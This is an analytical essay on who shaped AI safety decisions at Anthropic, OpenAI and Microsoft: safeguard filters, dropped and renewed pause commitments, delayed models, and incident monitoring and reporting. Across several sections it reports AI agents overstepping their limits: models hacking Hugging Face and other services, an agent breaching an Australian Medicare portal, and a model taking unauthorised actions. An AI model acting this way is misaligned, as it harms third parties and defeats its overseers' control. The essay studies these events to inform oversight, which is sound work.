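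Many departments had to help put the ASL-3 filters, which are hard to trick, in place. Engineers had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff had to decide which customers deserved exemptions, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The officer took part in many of these decisions and met regularly with people from the departments involved.

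Of those discussed here, this decision is probably the best evidence that a dedicated safety leader can change the outcome. One uncooperative team could have left a gap in the filters, and coordinating work that falls between departments is a standard reason for creating a specialist post. But the written policy also helped, because it gave busy colleagues a reason to cooperate. The information about the officer's role also comes from inside Anthropic.

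The safeguards took a lot of staff time and sometimes blocked harmless requests. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. That doesn't make the decision a bad one, since nobody could have known this in May 2025.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

The same policy became much harder to follow as the next level approached. Anthropic's staff generally understood that level to require protection against hackers backed by governments. The company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of needing this protection within two years, which probably left too little time to build it without pausing development, perhaps for years. Such a rule also puts pressure on the people who test the models, because an honest finding of danger could stop the whole company.

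Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a change that needed the board's approval but not the Long-Term Benefit Trust's.

An adviser who reported to the officer led the work on the new policy. He was a specialist, and he had pushed for about a year to loosen the safety rule. He may have been right, since a rule that distorts the tests could leave a company knowing less about its own models. But a company that wants its safety staff to challenge executives can't assume that they will always argue for the stricter option.

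### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put its Claude Mythos Preview model on general release. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the model as proof that the most advanced AI systems pose "very real risks to cybersecurity".

The decision presumably cost Anthropic sales, but the essay doesn't describe how the company made it. Since Anthropic handles cyber risks case by case, it probably relied on the Frontier Red Team's assessment and the company's own judgement rather than a fixed rule.

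In the same essay, Amodei asks for a law that would let the government block a model if a qualified third party's tests showed unacceptable risks. He had just shown that a company could hold back a model voluntarily, but he evidently didn't think the public should rely on companies doing so.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced further delays, and news reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it had delayed a model's release, as did Eadicicco. ABC News, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), reported that it had delayed training.

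Both happened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three separate decisions:

- **Training.** Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the paragraph in full.
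- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson quotes this passage.
- **Internal use.** Anthropic limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The six weeks therefore apply to training. The pause in releases lasts until the filters are good enough.

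Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. He used "we" for all three decisions and did not say in those passages who had proposed them or whether anyone had objected. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not "satisfied" with its progress by January, so the people who chose the delay will also judge whether it has achieved enough. Still, Anthropic delayed training after dropping its commitment to pause, which critics of the February change might not have expected.

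The delay has real drawbacks for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

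According to ABC News, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six weeks means losing as much progress as Anthropic would previously have made in twelve. But even if it lost all six weeks, Anthropic would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

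Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Still, a chief executive who sees this has less reason to fear that investors will punish the next delay.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving its successors. This change could matter more for accountability, because Anthropic's main policy lets it review some internal deployments months afterwards, while a fixed wait at least gives staff a chance to object first. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the whole industry.

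### OpenAI's pauses came earlier

OpenAI published its own post, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reported that OpenAI had taken "a similar step" with its next flagship model. This appears to misread the post, which refers to a pause in training and testing in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI called for shared limits in the post, but does not seem to have announced a new delay.

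OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

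On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. The framework, as well as the attack, therefore seems to have contributed to the pause, just as Anthropic's policy contributed to the safeguards for Opus 4. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays", and that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. The text names OpenAI as its author and doesn't identify anyone who ordered the pause.

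In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. A week later, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, she explained, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

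That is fairly good evidence that a head of safety who works under a research executive can still delay a launch. Two months after the merger, staff raised an objection, the company acted on it, and its head of safety defended the decision in public. But it isn't clear from Jain's statement whether she made the decision, recommended it or only explained it. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It had just disclosed the incidents with its agents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

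### Two tests that critics called inadequate

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It said the board had approved the test afterward.

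According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned that a test had gone ahead without the safety board's approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. The safety board might have made a good decision about the test, but nobody asked it in time. A rule that engineers could not start a test without a named person's approval would have been harder to bypass.

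The Washington Post reported that in 2024 OpenAI compressed its main tests of GPT-4o for severe risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that it planned a launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release.

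OpenAI had a head of Preparedness at the time, Aleksander Mądry, whom a former colleague considered unusually empowered. Perhaps he thought a week was enough, or perhaps he objected and was overruled. The launch date alone can't show which, but a record of any objection and the response to it would. The compressed tests are evidence that having a head of Preparedness did not guarantee enough time for testing, but not that he gave bad advice or that the launch was unsafe.

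### When Australia found out

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an Information Age article. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Who failed depends on when somebody at OpenAI first knew about the breach. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and it may not have noticed the breach for weeks. In that case, the main remedy would be better monitoring. If staff noticed the breach early, the warning stalled somewhere between the person who saw it and an executive who could have called the Australian government, and better monitoring would not have helped.

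The August document deals well with the first problem. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system identifies something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This gives people below the chief executive real authority to stop a model. But each team could wait for another to act, so OpenAI should name one person to make the decision.

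The document sets no deadline for telling an outside organisation that an OpenAI model has broken into its systems. This omission mattered in practice, because the document came out in August, before the Australian government knew about the breach. The person who tells a victim also needs the authority to send an incomplete warning. Otherwise the victim has to wait for a complete one, since lawyers and communications staff may have good reasons to want more certainty first.

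Developers can sometimes inform a government before they inform the public. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the US government first. But it is much easier for a developer to report a discovery to its own government than to admit to a foreign government that its model broke into that government's systems.

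### Who changed the outcome

| Decision | Risk | Who assessed it | Who decided | Main cost | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test, 2022 | Unpredictable behaviour by a new model | The joint safety board, but only afterwards | Microsoft | None at the time | Press reports and Microsoft's replies |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Severe misuse | OpenAI's testers, in about a week | OpenAI's management | Strain on staff | Press reports and OpenAI's test results |
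| Opus 4 safeguards, 2025 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic's specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff time and blocked requests | Detailed company documents |
| End of Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2026 | Continuing without adequate protection | An adviser to the officer led the rewrite | Board, after consulting the trust | A weaker constraint on management | Both versions of the policy |
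| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Probably the Frontier Red Team | Not named | Lost sales | Company statements |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Models escaping control and attacking others | Not named | Not named | Delayed research and extra computing | Detailed for August, brief for September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra delay, 2026 | Unauthorised actions | OpenAI's researchers | Not named | A postponed launch | A statement by the head of safety systems |
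| Anthropic's pauses, November 2026 | Theft, misuse and poor alignment | Not named | "We", as the chief executive put it | At least six weeks and the work of over 100 staff | The chief executive's essay |

Chief executives appear to matter most in large decisions, because only someone with authority over the whole company can postpone training, delay products and move more than 100 people out of the teams that build models. A Responsible Scaling Officer could recommend all of that but could hardly carry it out alone. This supports keeping the chief executive accountable for the largest decisions, even where a specialist does most of the work of preparing them.

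Specialists had their clearest influence earlier in the process, when they ran the tests, coordinated the filters for Opus 4 and designed Anthropic's new policy. These records contain no case of a specialist stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted. That may be because no specialist could, or because executives backed down before a dispute became public.

Other staff did more than their job titles would suggest. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, a former researcher publicly disclosed the missing approval for Bing, and an employee told a director about it in a hallway. A head of safety is useful if colleagues bring such warnings to her, but the company also needs another way for staff to raise them in case she is absent or part of the problem.

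Governments had little direct influence on these decisions, although they can intervene. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Amodei now wants to give a federal body the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted, according to Johnson. That would move part of the decision outside the company, but someone there would still have to tell the government what the model can do.

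### Why these cases can't show what a safety post achieves

A simple count of these decisions would be misleading. OpenAI had a head of Preparedness when it launched GPT-4o after a week of tests, but not when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This doesn't show that removing the post made OpenAI more careful, because by September 2026 its models were far more dangerous and had already attacked other companies.

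Incidents explain the timing of several pauses at least as well as anyone's job title does. OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face and again after it disclosed the problems with its agents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training earlier in the year amid concerns about attacks by AI agents. Anthropic's training delay in November is an exception if Amodei's explanation is right, but by then the whole industry was under pressure to slow down.

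The stated reason may also be incomplete. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports a suspicion that developers could use safety pauses as an excuse for failed training runs, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. The article also reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter and that some investors were disappointed with its growth. Such losses make a voluntary delay more expensive and therefore more impressive, but they also give a company a stronger motive to disguise a failure. OpenAI described its new security controls in detail, which makes it unlikely that the pause was only an excuse.

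Publicity skews the sample in both directions, because companies announce delays that make them look responsible and journalists look for launches that seem reckless. Neither is likely to notice a risk officer who persuades a product team to fix a filter a month before launch, so that the launch goes ahead on time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious. A list of its best-known delays would show only some of these decisions.

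Outside evaluators could collect better evidence. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have. If developers also showed such evaluators their internal recommendations, the evaluators could record what the safety specialist advised before each launch, what the product team wanted, and what the chief executive chose. Records of even 50 ordinary decisions would show more about the value of a safety post than another famous pause would, because they would show how often the specialist disagreed with the original plan and how often the plan changed.
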